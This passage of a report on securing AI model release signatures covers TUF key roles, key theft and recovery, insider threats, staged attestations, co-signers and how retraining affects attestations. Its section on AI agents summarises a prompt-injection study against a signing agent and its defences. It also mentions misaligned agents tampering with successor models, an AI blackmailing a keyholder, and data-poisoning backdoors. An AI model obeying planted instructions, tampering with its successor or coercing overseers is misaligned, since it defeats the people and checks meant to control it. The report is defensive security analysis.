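A thief who has only the targets keys can't make clients accept a forged targets list, because a client ignores a new targets list until a snapshot file lists it, and ignores a new snapshot file until a timestamp file lists that. A thief who has the root keys needs no others, because the root keys can be used to appoint new keys for every other role.

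The protection is weaker if a server signs the snapshot file automatically. A thief with the targets keys could upload a false list and have the server sign a snapshot that includes it, without stealing the snapshot or timestamp key. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have almost full control over content. Having a person approve each snapshot seems worthwhile for safety documents.

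### How a client checks for updates

A client that wants the laboratory's latest safety report goes through these steps:

1. It starts from a root file that came with its software and downloads any newer ones.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, whose hash must match the one in the timestamp file. No list may have a lower version number than in the previous snapshot.
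4. It downloads the targets list and any delegated list it needs. Their versions must match the snapshot.
5. It downloads the report and compares its length and hash with the list.

The timestamp role stops freeze attacks. An attacker can still block the connection, but the client will detect this when its last timestamp file expires. The snapshot role stops mix-and-match attacks, because the laboratory never signed a snapshot that combined the March manifest list with the May safety list.

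The snapshot role also provides most of the protection against rollback. It covers every list, so it protects a client even for documents the client has never downloaded. A new client has no earlier version numbers to compare, so only the expiry dates protect it from an old copy of the whole repository.

The laboratory can withdraw a safety attestation by signing a new list that omits it, so that clients that request the attestation no longer find it. The laboratory can't withdraw a log receipt this way.

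### Replacing a stolen key

Publishers without a root role have struggled to replace a suspect key. In August 2008, someone broke into the server that signed official packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. Samuel and colleagues recount that Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have obtained. At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed the key had stayed inside its hardware, but it had no secure way to make users stop trusting the key or the malicious packages.

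In TUF, a different set of keys introduces the replacement. Suppose the thief took the example laboratory's targets keys on 10 June, and the laboratory's current root file is version 3. On 1 July it would proceed as follows:

1. The root holders write version 4, which lists new targets keys and leaves out the stolen ones. Three of the five sign it.
2. The new targets holders check the list of files, give it a higher version number and sign it. The laboratory then signs a new snapshot and timestamp file and publishes everything.
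3. A client that last connected when version 2 was current downloads version 3 and then version 4. It checks that enough keys from the previous version have signed each new one, and enough keys from the new version as well.
4. When it finds no version 5, it checks that version 4 has not expired. From then on, it rejects any list signed only with the stolen keys, whatever date the thief writes in it.

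The client has to download every version in between because the root keys may have changed in any of them. If version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, version 2 needs two signatures from keys in version 1 and three from keys in version 2. The client accepts the versions in between even if they have expired, so it can catch up after years offline.

If the thief has taken only one or two of the five root keys, the holders can replace them in the same way, and clients are never at risk. Replacing a delegated key is simpler still, because the targets key holders only have to sign a new list.

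A thief who had the snapshot and timestamp keys could also carry out a fast-forward attack, signing files with very high version numbers so that clients later reject the laboratory's genuine files as too old. To prevent this, clients delete their saved snapshot and timestamp files when a new root file changes either role's keys.

Recovery can still be slow for a client whose connection the thief controls. The thief can withhold version 4, and the client will keep trusting the stolen keys until the expiry of a file that the thief cannot re-sign.

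### What happens to older statements

Revoking the stolen keys also invalidates every genuine list the laboratory signed with them. The new holders of the targets keys have to decide which documents to list again. They don't need to alter the documents, because a list contains only hashes. But they should compute the hashes from copies they know are genuine, not from those in the repository, where the thief may have made changes.

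If customers still use the March manifest, the holders can add it to the new list. They can also add the correction notice of 20 June once its author has confirmed it. Leaving out the thief's backdated safety report is enough to make clients reject it.

A new listing in July, like a new signature, is not evidence of what the laboratory claimed in March, so the genuine safety report still needs an independent timestamp from March. The laboratory could get a timestamp for every targets list it signs. Each timestamp would date all the documents in that list, and the series of lists would show when the laboratory withdrew each document. The laboratory would have to archive the lists itself, because The Update Framework requires publishers to keep every version of the root file available but doesn't require them to keep old targets lists.

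Samuel and colleagues call their approach forward-secure. Against a thief who steals the current targets keys, it is strictly forward-secure only if the laboratory has replaced and erased its earlier keys and a reader checks each old list against the root file from that time. Ordinary clients don't check old lists this way, because they only check what is valid now.

A publisher can also keep an old key listed for checking past signatures. Sigstore's *root-signing* includes an old certificate that Fulcio, its certificate authority, no longer uses to issue new certificates, so that clients can still verify the ones issued under it. Sigstore's signing instructions show how to label a listed certificate with its purpose and a status such as "Active". This works well for a key that was simply retired, but if the key was stolen, readers would still have to apply the acceptance rule for timestamps.

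### An illustrative layout for the laboratory

The illustrative layout below gives manifests, evaluation reports and safety attestations separate delegated keys. It does not describe any real laboratory's practice.

| Role | Keys needed | What its holders sign | New file at least every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 of 5, offline | Keys for the top-level roles | Year |
| Targets | 2 of 3, offline | The three delegations, but no documents | 6 months |
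| Manifests | 2 of 3, release team | List of files in `manifests/` | 3 months |
| Evaluations | 2 of 3, evaluation team | List of files in `evaluations/` | 3 months |
| Safety | 3 of 5, safety team and managers | List of files in `safety/` | 3 months |
| Snapshot | 1, after a person approves | Current version of every list | Week |
| Timestamp | 1, automated | Latest snapshot | Day |

Each safety attestation would include the manifest's root hash and the hash of the evaluation report it relies on. The laboratory would also get an outside timestamp for every document, because TUF doesn't prove when anyone signed it.

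Suppose the thief of 10 June takes two of the evaluation team's keys. The thief can't issue a safety attestation with them, because clients accept evaluation keys only for files in the evaluations folder. The thief can list a false evaluation report, but the person who approves the next snapshot may notice the unexpected report. If the false report is approved, the safety attestation will still contain the hash of the genuine one. TUF doesn't check that this hash matches the listed report, so readers would need other software to do that.

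If the thief takes the timestamp key instead and controls a customer's connection, the customer could miss a correction for up to a week, until the snapshot file expires. If the thief also has the snapshot key, they could hide a new safety attestation for up to three months.

Separating the keys doesn't protect against theft of the delegating role's own keys. That role keeps its authority after it delegates, and clients check its list before the delegated ones. Someone with two targets keys could therefore list a false safety attestation directly or reassign all three folders to new keys, though clients would see the change only after a snapshot included it.

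Hubs such as Hugging Face could carry the laboratory's files and lists as mirrors, which need little trust under TUF. If each hub ran its own TUF repository instead, users would have several roots and have to decide which one to trust for this laboratory. McCann points out that TUF assumes a single trusted repository and can't prove which registry distributed a file. Users also have to run a TUF client, because downloading the release in a browser and checking only the manifest's signature gives no protection against rollback or freezing.

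### The burden of many keys

The illustrative layout has 21 keys. Even if the laboratory published nothing new, the holders of the root, targets and delegated keys would have to meet at least 15 times a year and make 35 individual signatures to replace expiring files. Someone would also have to approve 52 snapshots a year.

Samuel and colleagues warn that small organisations with too many keys are likely to store several of them together, so a thief who finds one finds them all. They recommend thresholds only for the root and targets roles, where requiring even two keys to sign gives some protection. Thomson Reuters' deployment is even simpler. According to its status page, one person's signature is enough for the root file, and the same person signs the targets file. Anyone who stole that person's root key could take over the whole repository.

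As a compromise, Sigstore has the same five people serve as root and targets holders, to limit the number of offline keys. A thief with three of their keys gains no extra power, because the root role already controls everything. But the holders must take out their root keys every time the targets list changes. The example laboratory could do the same, which would leave it with 18 keys. Its risk would be lower than Sigstore's because its top-level targets list contains only delegations and would seldom change.

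Online keys are the easiest to steal, but replacing one can still take a lot of work. In Sigstore's staging repository, where the project tests changes, the holders of the root keys must sign again whenever an online snapshot or timestamp key is replaced. Sigstore expects each holder to review the changes, sign with a hardware key and submit the signature.

### Root changes at Sigstore and clients that fall behind

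Sigstore has the best-documented series of root changes. When it created its first root in June 2021, it planned for its five keyholders to meet every four months and publish an updated root, partly to check whether anyone had lost a device, according to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021). One keyholder left in July 2022 and was replaced. By January 2025, the project was discussing version 12, which is close to the planned pace. Sigstore did not describe any of these changes as a response to a stolen key, so they are evidence that regular replacement works but not evidence about recovery from a theft.

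Clients can also fall behind when the trust root changes. Sigstore's *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* warned users about a new root whose only change was to adopt the latest version of the TUF specification. Releases of Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, from before August 2023 could not load the new root, and neither could Sigstore's Rust client. Sigstore's tests (2024) date the preparations to March 2024, when the first compatible release of Cosign was little more than six months old.

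Old clients can also discourage holders from changing keys. jku (2025), a member of the Sigstore project, reported in *yubikey updates* that a flaw could let an attacker duplicate the keys on some or all of the hardware devices the root holders use. The attacker would need the device, its PIN and special equipment, so jku suggested phasing the keys out without urgency. One possible fix was to switch signature algorithms, but some clients might not support the new one. A laboratory that moves its root to ML-DSA will probably face the same problem.

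Changing an algorithm can take years when there are very many clients. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key that secures the Domain Name System, which translates those names into addresses. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) allows four years to replace this key, from making the new one in 2027 to retiring the old one in 2030.

A company that runs a model on an isolated network can't fetch a new timestamp file every day. It can bring in fresh files by hand, or ignore the expiry dates and give up protection against freeze attacks. Petrov (2026), who set up a private copy of Sigstore, found it inconvenient to copy trusted keys to every environment by hand and distributed them with TUF instead. That helps only if the machines can reach a repository, which could be inside the company.

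Expiry dates also depend on the client's clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set the clock back can hide that a file has expired. TUF's designers list support for users with wrong clocks as unfinished work.

### Losing the root keys

If three of the laboratory's five root holders lose their keys, nobody can sign a new root file. Clients accept updates only until the current file expires, up to a year later. The laboratory has to send every user a new root file another way, such as in a new version of the client software.

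Theft of three root keys is worse, because the thief can replace the root file before the laboratory does. Suppose both the thief and the laboratory sign a version 4. Each client keeps whichever one it receives first. A client with the thief's version accepts version 5 only if the thief's keys signed it, so it rejects the laboratory's. The laboratory can't recover these clients through TUF. The specification describes safe recovery as nearly impossible, because the thief may also have installed malware on users' machines.

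*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for digital identifiers, addresses this race with "pre-rotation". The owner makes the next key in advance and publishes only its hash. A change of key is valid only if the new key matches that hash, so a thief who has only the current key can't replace it. A root file could contain such hashes for the next set of root keys, but the TUF specification doesn't provide for them, and clients would need new software to check them. The laboratory would also have to store the next keys separately from the current ones, or a single break-in could expose both.

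A customer who first installs a client in July needs to start with a genuine root file, and TUF leaves it to the publisher to supply one. If the customer gets the client from a website the thief controls, the client can contain a root file with the thief's keys, and files signed with those keys will pass every later check.

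## Laboratories with many insiders

The root file lists the keys customers should trust, but anyone who controls one of those keys inside the laboratory can sign with it. An insider here is anyone or anything that can cause a key to sign, or can change the files before they are signed. This definition includes a contractor, a thief with an engineer's password and an AI agent, but excludes most employees.

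### Insiders by access

The table matches each kind of insider to the four failures that news reports call a compromise: a copied key, a key that signs for the wrong person, files corrupted before an honest signing, and a false statement from the authorised signer.

| Insider | What the access allows | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who hold keys | Sign directly, or copy a key that no device protects | Copied key, wrong person, falsehood |
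| Staff who can change what the signer sees | Swap weights or edit test results before the signature | Corrupted files |
| Administrators of login and build systems | Act as another user, lower an approval threshold, alter a build | Wrong person, corrupted files |
| Contractors and suppliers | Whatever their accounts permit, which may be more than anyone intended | Wrong person, corrupted files |
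| People under coercion | Everything their normal job allows | The same as for their job |
| Outsiders with a stolen staff account | Everything the account allows until the laboratory closes it | Wrong person, corrupted files, sometimes a copied key |
| AI agents that can request signatures | Submit documents for signing, and sometimes write them too | Wrong person, corrupted files |

Job titles may not show who has this access. An administrator who has never touched a signing key may still be able to reset an approver's password and approve a report in that person's name. Coercion is even harder to spot because the victim uses their own login and laptop. RAND, a US research organisation, groups extortion and bribery with insider threats in its list of attacks on AI companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*.

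Contractors have already gone beyond their permitted access at one frontier laboratory. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip in April 2026, but the path had been open for several weeks. The API key gave access only to models, but a similar flaw in a signing service would put every signature from those weeks in doubt.

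### Why headcount matters

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 people can each trigger a signature alone, and that each has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year. If the 200 outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. With five people it would be 0.5%. The 0.1% is an invented figure, so the comparison between rules matters more than any single result:

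| Who can trigger a signature | Chance in a year that enough of them are compromised |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 200 | 18% |
| Any 2 of 200 together | 1.7% |
| Any 1 of 10 | 1.0% |
| Any 2 of 10 together | 0.0045% |

Cutting the list from 200 people to 10 helps more than requiring a second approver from the original 200. Doing both reduces the risk by a factor of about 4,000. The two-person figures somewhat overstate the risk in one respect, because they include cases where two unconnected attackers each compromise one person in the same year.

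The weak assumption in these figures is that each person is compromised independently. If everyone's risk came from a single event that always compromised all 200 people at once, the first figure would fall from 18% to 0.1%. But in the smallest group, a shared cause would raise the risk. If half of each approver's 0.1% came from an event that compromised all ten together, such as a takeover of the login system, the last figure would rise from 0.0045% to about 0.05%.

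### Guidance on insiders

The best-known security guidance for AI laboratories, RAND (2024), is about preventing the theft of model weights and explicitly leaves the integrity of models out of scope. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels. The second level doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The third is meant to stop insiders, and calls for an insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive operations and fewer people with access to the weights.

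The experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Their objection is weaker for signing keys, because many researchers use the weights every day but hardly anyone needs to sign a release.

Other parts of the guidance don't apply to signing keys. A frontier model fills terabytes, so at the fourth level RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. An Ed25519 signing key is 32 bytes and a forged signature is 64, so no practical speed limit would stop either from leaving. A later RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, which are spread through code, documents and people's memories, but it is also about keeping secrets.

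*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) addresses unauthorised changes to models. It rates nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and notes that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. It recommends that several people authorise each deployment, that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and that a log record who approved it and after what tests. It concedes that many of its measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

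Laboratories disclose less about their controls. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in insider threat safeguards for unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy requires security against insiders and recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. A customer can't tell from these accounts how many people at either company could trigger a release signature.

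The usual risk categories also leave out forgery. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) classes the theft of a model's weights, or their deliberate and malicious modification, as a critical safety incident. A forged safety report about unchanged weights involves neither. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions are central. That scope is reasonable, but it means the report's conclusion that risk is "very low but not negligible" does not cover the risk from insiders.

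### A signature at each stage

A single signature on the day of release can't rule out earlier tampering by an insider, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication. For the example laboratory's March release, the sequence could be:

1. The pre-training team signs *h*₁, the root hash of its final checkpoint.
2. The post-training team, which turns that checkpoint into a usable assistant, signs the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂). This states which checkpoint it started from and which it produced.
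3. The evaluation team signs *h*₂ together with the hash of its report.
4. The release team checks that each statement starts from the hash where the previous one ended, then signs the manifest for *h*₂.

If someone swaps the weights after the evaluation, the manifest will contain a different hash, *h*₂′, and the release team's check will fail. If the release team made the swap, anyone with the evaluation team's statement can see the mismatch. The laboratory has to give each team its own key, because a shared key would let the last team rewrite the earlier statements. Any legitimate change, such as compressing the weights for release, needs a signed statement too.

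The Coalition argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the systems that generate the model and the systems that sign the attestation. This is true only if different people run those systems. At a laboratory where one group administers both, a single administrator may be able to compromise both.

The chain also can't show that a team did honest work. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main way to corrupt a model. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Weights poisoned this way are already corrupted when they come out of training, so every hash in the chain matches. The signatures are useful mainly after someone has found the backdoor, when investigators can use them to work out which team's stage to examine.

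Smaller stages would narrow the search, but training changes the weights so often that there is no stable hash to compare. Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the weights, data and settings at every step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. Checking a finished model is much easier. They recommend periodically comparing the hash of the deployed model with that of the approved model, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. For a closed model, this check matters more than a signed download because customers never receive the weights.

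### What published signing designs assume

Some recent designs for signing in AI systems leave insiders out altogether. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, sign the requests that language models send to outside tools. Their "manifest" describes one such request and not a model release, but the machinery is similar: a policy check, a signature from a protected key, verification and a public log. They limit an attacker's chance of success to

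*P* ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/*T* + 2^(−κ)

The first term is the chance of forging a signature and the last is the chance of defeating the hash function. The middle term covers the replay of an old request, where *T* is how long a request stays valid and ε is the uncertainty in timing. If λ and κ are both 128, the first and last terms are each about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

The formula has no term for misuse by someone who is allowed to use the key. Jamshidi and colleagues treat insiders, dishonest verification servers, compromised auditors and the extraction of keys from hardware modules as out of scope, and say these threats call for further mechanisms, such as threshold signatures and independent monitoring. An insider risk of even one in a million would be far larger than both cryptographic terms. In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of malformed, expired and replayed requests.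 This is good evidence about how it handles such requests, but not about the risk from staff.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a far more dangerous attacker, an AI with unlimited intelligence that wants to cause a catastrophe. In its design, a separate module checks each of the AI's commands against rules that people have signed, and blocks or corrects any that break them. The signer's key is stored on a chip in a USB device, and the policy is that the "private key never leaves the chip".

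Wang and colleagues list nine ways to attack the system and argue that their design and assumptions together block all of them. The list includes a leaked key but not a keyholder who willingly signs a bad rule. They assume away physical attacks and make signing by several people optional. It should probably be compulsory, because an AI as capable as the attacker they describe might persuade or blackmail the person with the USB device, and the chip would sign whatever that person submitted.

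The assumption that a key can't leave its hardware also depends on how staff manage the hardware, as eMudhra's faulty export showed.

### AI agents that request signatures

An AI agent with access to a signing service is an insider that reads a lot of untrusted text. Someone can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its operator. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, call this a confused-deputy problem, in which an outsider gets the agent to use its authority for the wrong purpose. Keeping the key in hardware prevents a leak but not this kind of misuse.

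In this design, before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the SHA-256 hash of the exact document to be signed through a channel the agent can't use. The system rejects any request with a different hash. If the operator can't know the document in advance, a person must approve the request. Other layers limit which tools the agent can call and how many signatures it can request in a session.

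Sambrook and Sovio tested three language models with instructions planted in the material they read, in 144 trials without the protective layers and 144 with them. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of the unprotected trials and none of the protected ones, though with 144 protected trials the true rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. The models completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, so the protection didn't interfere with that work. The researchers left a fourth model out of the combined figures because it resisted nearly every attack unaided and so couldn't show whether the protection worked.

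They also tried using a language model to judge whether each request matched what the operator had asked for. It blocked all the attacks in one set of 60 trials and none in a harder set of 60. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the guarantee must depend on the registered hash and the human approver, and treat the language model as a way to interrupt people less often.

The human approver is the less certain of the two. In the attack trials that reached this step, nobody answered and the request expired, while in the harmless trials software approved requests automatically. The experiments therefore don't measure how often a tired employee would approve a bad request. The researchers acknowledge this danger. They also exclude a compromised operating system, and their prototype keeps an ordinary log that an intruder could alter.

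The stronger form of protection suits a safety report because the report's text is final before anyone signs it. The example laboratory's approvers could read the report and register its hash themselves, leaving the agent with only the clerical work. An agent that signs thousands of test results can't work this way, so it should have a separate key that readers accept for test results but not for safety attestations.

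AI agents can also be a threat without any outsider's help. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents, whose goals differ from their developers' intentions, as attackers. An agent that helps train its successor would have many opportunities to tamper with it. An agent that both runs an evaluation and requests the signature on the result therefore has too much access, just as a person with both jobs would.

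### Fewer paths, separate approvers

The laboratory should first list every route to a valid signature, including release servers, test scripts, emergency procedures and old administrator accounts, and close most of them. Builds should be isolated from the signing identity because an approval rule for ten people does little to protect the key if 190 others can reach it through a build job.

The remaining approvers should report to different managers. Suppose the ten approvers form two teams of five, each team's manager can pressure the whole team into signing, and each manager has the same illustrative 0.1% yearly risk of being compromised as each approver. If any two approvers can sign, one compromised manager is enough, and the yearly risk rises from 0.0045% to about 0.2%. If readers instead require the two signatures to come from different teams, each team must have a compromised approver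 or manager, and the risk is about 0.0036%.

Readers can enforce the second rule only if they can tell which team signed. An ordinary threshold signature from all ten doesn't show this, so each team needs either a separate key for each member or one key for the whole team.

Someone outside the signing team should keep the log. RAND's recommendations for its fourth level include hardware protection of monitoring logs and automatic alerts for unusual entries. The list of intended releases needs the same protection, because an insider who can edit it can add a forged release so that the list matches the log. It is better for the evaluation team to record what it approved and for the security team to compare that record with the log.

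These rules slow down every signature, including urgent ones. The laboratory could require fewer approvers to withdraw a safety attestation than to issue one. An insider could abuse this to withdraw a genuine attestation, which would be disruptive, but the laboratory could reissue it the next day. A false attestation could do more harm, because a customer may deploy a dangerous model before the laboratory withdraws the attestation.

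### An outside co-signer

Everyone inside the laboratory shares an employer, and often a login system and a building, while a co-signer at another organisation shares much less with them. If readers accept a safety attestation only when both the laboratory and the outside co-signer have signed it, each with its own key, an attacker has to succeed at both organisations.

The outsider's signature needs a precise meaning. It could mean only that the co-signer received a report with this hash on this date, which would make a later substitution detectable but would not show that the contents are accurate. A stronger meaning would be that the co-signer ran certain tests on the checkpoint with hash *h*₂ and got the results in the report. Readers could easily mistake the weaker meaning for the stronger one, so the attestation should name the kind of check in a machine-readable field.

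METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, already does something close to the stronger kind of review. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report and other materials for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was harsher. It examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR stated publicly that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

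An outsider can evidently read confidential material and still disagree in public. But these reviews were published alongside the laboratory's reports, so a customer who never looked for them would not know of the disagreement. If customers' software required METR's signature, they would see that it was missing.

This would give the co-signer a veto, so a slow or overcautious co-signer could hold up a useful correction. One that depends on the laboratory for income or access may be reluctant to refuse. The co-signer has insiders too, though they can't issue anything without the laboratory's signature. For contested judgements about risk, a signed dissent may be more informative than a refusal because it gives the co-signer's reasons.

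### When management authorises a false statement

Suppose the example laboratory's chief executive knows that the model failed a safety test and orders a report that it passed. The approvers obey, the hashes match, the timestamp is accurate and the log contains the entry. The report is false even though no key has leaked, nobody has exceeded their authority, and every design for protecting keys has worked as intended.

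Banerjee and Aarne explain that executives are hard to constrain because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents. Approvers from different reporting lines offer less protection against executives, because all the lines lead to the same people at the top.

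Separate signatures do make obedience more visible. If readers expect the head of evaluation to sign and that person refuses, the laboratory must publish without the signature or appoint someone who will sign. If the history of root and delegation files is public, outsiders could see that the evaluation key changed a few days before the report appeared. The change may have an innocent explanation, but a regulator would know to ask about it. A threshold signature would hide the refusal if enough other holders agreed to sign.

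An outside co-signer helps if it has its own evidence. A reviewer who sees only the laboratory's documents can test the reasoning but may not notice invented results. To catch a false pass, the co-signer would have to run the test itself, on weights whose hash it had computed, or at least choose some of the questions and watch the run. Laboratories may resist giving that much access to an unreleased model, and an executive could still supply a checkpoint other than the one customers will use. Comparing the hashes of the tested and deployed models would expose the substitution, as long as the laboratory doesn't control the comparison.

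The signature is still useful after the lie comes out. A dated signature stops the laboratory from denying what it said or when it said it. With individual signatures, investigators also know who approved the report and can ask each of them what they had seen. Some signers may have believed the report, since a false statement can be an honest mistake. According to The Next Web, the safety report that disclosed the contractors' misuse at Anthropic corrected an earlier one.

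## Frequent retraining and the life of a safety attestation

An accurate safety report can still mislead readers if the model changes after the test. The example laboratory tested checkpoint *h*₂ and released it on 1 March. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes the model in April and keeps the product name. If a customer reads the March report in May, the signature is still valid and the report is still true of *h*₂, but the customer is using the fine-tuned model.

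### What a product name refers to

A customer who calls a hosted model by name gets a service made of many parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, and serving software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

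In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. There was similar uncertainty after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate harmful images. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

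A model name that includes a date may be served by many configurations, although it looks safer because developers treat it as frozen. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, with fixed settings and from one account, and collected 69,600 responses. Each response included a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. The number of fingerprints per name ranged from 37 for one dated version of GPT-4o to 223 for the undated name GPT-4.1. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses for any name.

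This shows that outsiders can't use the fingerprint to confirm that they have reached the configuration an evaluator tested. A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the weights changed, because a different server or software version might also produce one, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

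The test needs an exact name too. If the evaluation team replaces 50 faulty questions and keeps the test's title, scores from before and after the change measure different things.

### Forged, false, withdrawn, expired or outdated

When a safety attestation can't be relied on, the reader needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the reason. All five attestations in this table can carry a valid signature.

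| Attestation | What happened | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | Someone without authority signed it | A missing or late timestamp, or the laboratory's own records |
| False | An authorised signer made a wrong claim about the checkpoint | Repeating the test |
| Withdrawn | The signer no longer stands by it | A signed withdrawal notice or a current list |
| Expired | Its end date passed and nobody renewed it | The date in the attestation |
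| Outdated | It is true of an older checkpoint or setup | Comparing hashes |

Only the forgery requires a new signing key. The laboratory should also avoid calling a false report "outdated", because that would hide that it was never true.

The safety attestation should also have an expiry date, because a conclusion that the model is safe to deploy can become wrong even if the model doesn't change, for instance when someone publishes a new way around its refusals. The expiry date makes the laboratory review the evidence again, and it protects readers who never receive a withdrawal notice. The evaluation report doesn't need an expiry date, because the model's February score remains a correct record of that test.

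A withdrawal notice should be timestamped and include the hash of the attestation it cancels and the reason for the withdrawal. Removing the attestation from the list of current attestations stops customers from relying on it, but they can't tell from the removal whether the laboratory found an error or retired the product.

### What a durable attestation contains

The following invented attestation covers the March release. The hashes are shortened.

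```
Kind        Safety attestation
Model       Manifest root sha256:9f2c...e1 (checkpoint h2)
Made from   Checkpoint sha256:41b7...0d, post-training run 118
Setup       sha256:c803...5a (system prompt, filters, tools,
            sampling settings, serving software)
Test        "Cyber refusal", version 3.2
            code sha256:77d0...b4, questions sha256:e5a9...13
Run         24 February, 400 requests, one attempt each
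Result      0 answers with working attack code
            (95% upper limit on the true rate: 0.75%)
Claim       In this setup, the model rarely or never gives
            working attack code for requests of these kinds
Basis       The laboratory's own test, no outside check
Signers     Head of evaluation, head of security
Valid       1 March to 30 May
Replaces    Nothing
Status      Address of the list of withdrawals
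```

The model, setup and test fields specify what the laboratory tested and how. The setup field is a hash of a longer file, so the laboratory can keep its system prompt confidential and still show the file to an auditor later. The result includes the number of requests because no failures in 400 attempts is weaker evidence than no failures in 40,000. The basis field shows whether the laboratory ran the test itself, so readers don't mistake its own test for an outside one.

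The "Replaces" field in a renewed or corrected attestation contains the hash of the previous one. The timestamp token and log receipt aren't fields, because the laboratory gets them only after signing.

### One model from March to May

Here is what happens to the same model over the next two months. The setup hash is *c*₁ at first.

| Date | Step | Weights | Setup | Does the March attestation apply? |
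|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Release | *h*₂ | *c*₁ | Yes |
| 10 April | Fine-tuning for customer support | *h*₃ | *c*₁ | No |
| 20 April | Quantization to 4 bits | *h*₄ | *c*₁ | No |
| 4 May | Redeployment with a new system prompt | *h*₄ | *c*₂ | No |

Like the teams before it, the fine-tuning team can sign a statement that it made *h*₃ from *h*₂, but the March test result doesn't carry over to *h*₃. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the evaluation team has to run the test again on *h*₃.

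Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small separate file, called an adapter. The attestation then has to list both files, because neither file alone is the model it covers.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the numbers the model computes with, so *h*₄ needs its own test too. The redeployment in May changes no weights, so a customer who compares only weight hashes would wrongly accept an April test of *h*₄ for the May service.

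Repeating every test after every edit to a prompt may be too expensive. The laboratory could instead sign a judgement, with its reasons, that the April result probably still holds for *c*₂. This is legitimate as long as readers can tell the judgement from a test result, and the "Basis" field can also be used to mark that difference.

### Signed weights and the file people run

People who run models on their own computers often download a quantized copy made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers the full-precision weights, not this copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether an outsider could link such a copy to the signed weights by quantizing those weights again and comparing the hashes.

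They write the quantized file as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *W* is the full-precision weights and θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. *C* is calibration data showing which weights matter most, *M* is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer, and *E* is the environment, meaning the quantizing program's version, the compiler and the type of processor. To get the same *Q*, the outsider needs all five.

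The environment matters because processors round arithmetic differently. The program splits the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block, and a rounding difference can make it choose another scale, which changes the stored weights. For example, when computing 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61 with three significant digits, a processor that rounds the product before subtracting gets 5.61 − 5.61 = 0, while one that multiplies and subtracts in a single step and rounds only at the end gets −0.0012.

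In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two had no usable model file, and none of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, so none met the researchers' standard for independent verification. For 148 of the 198, an outsider could still obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data. That count is generous because the parent model's weights were enough for a fine-tuned model to be included.

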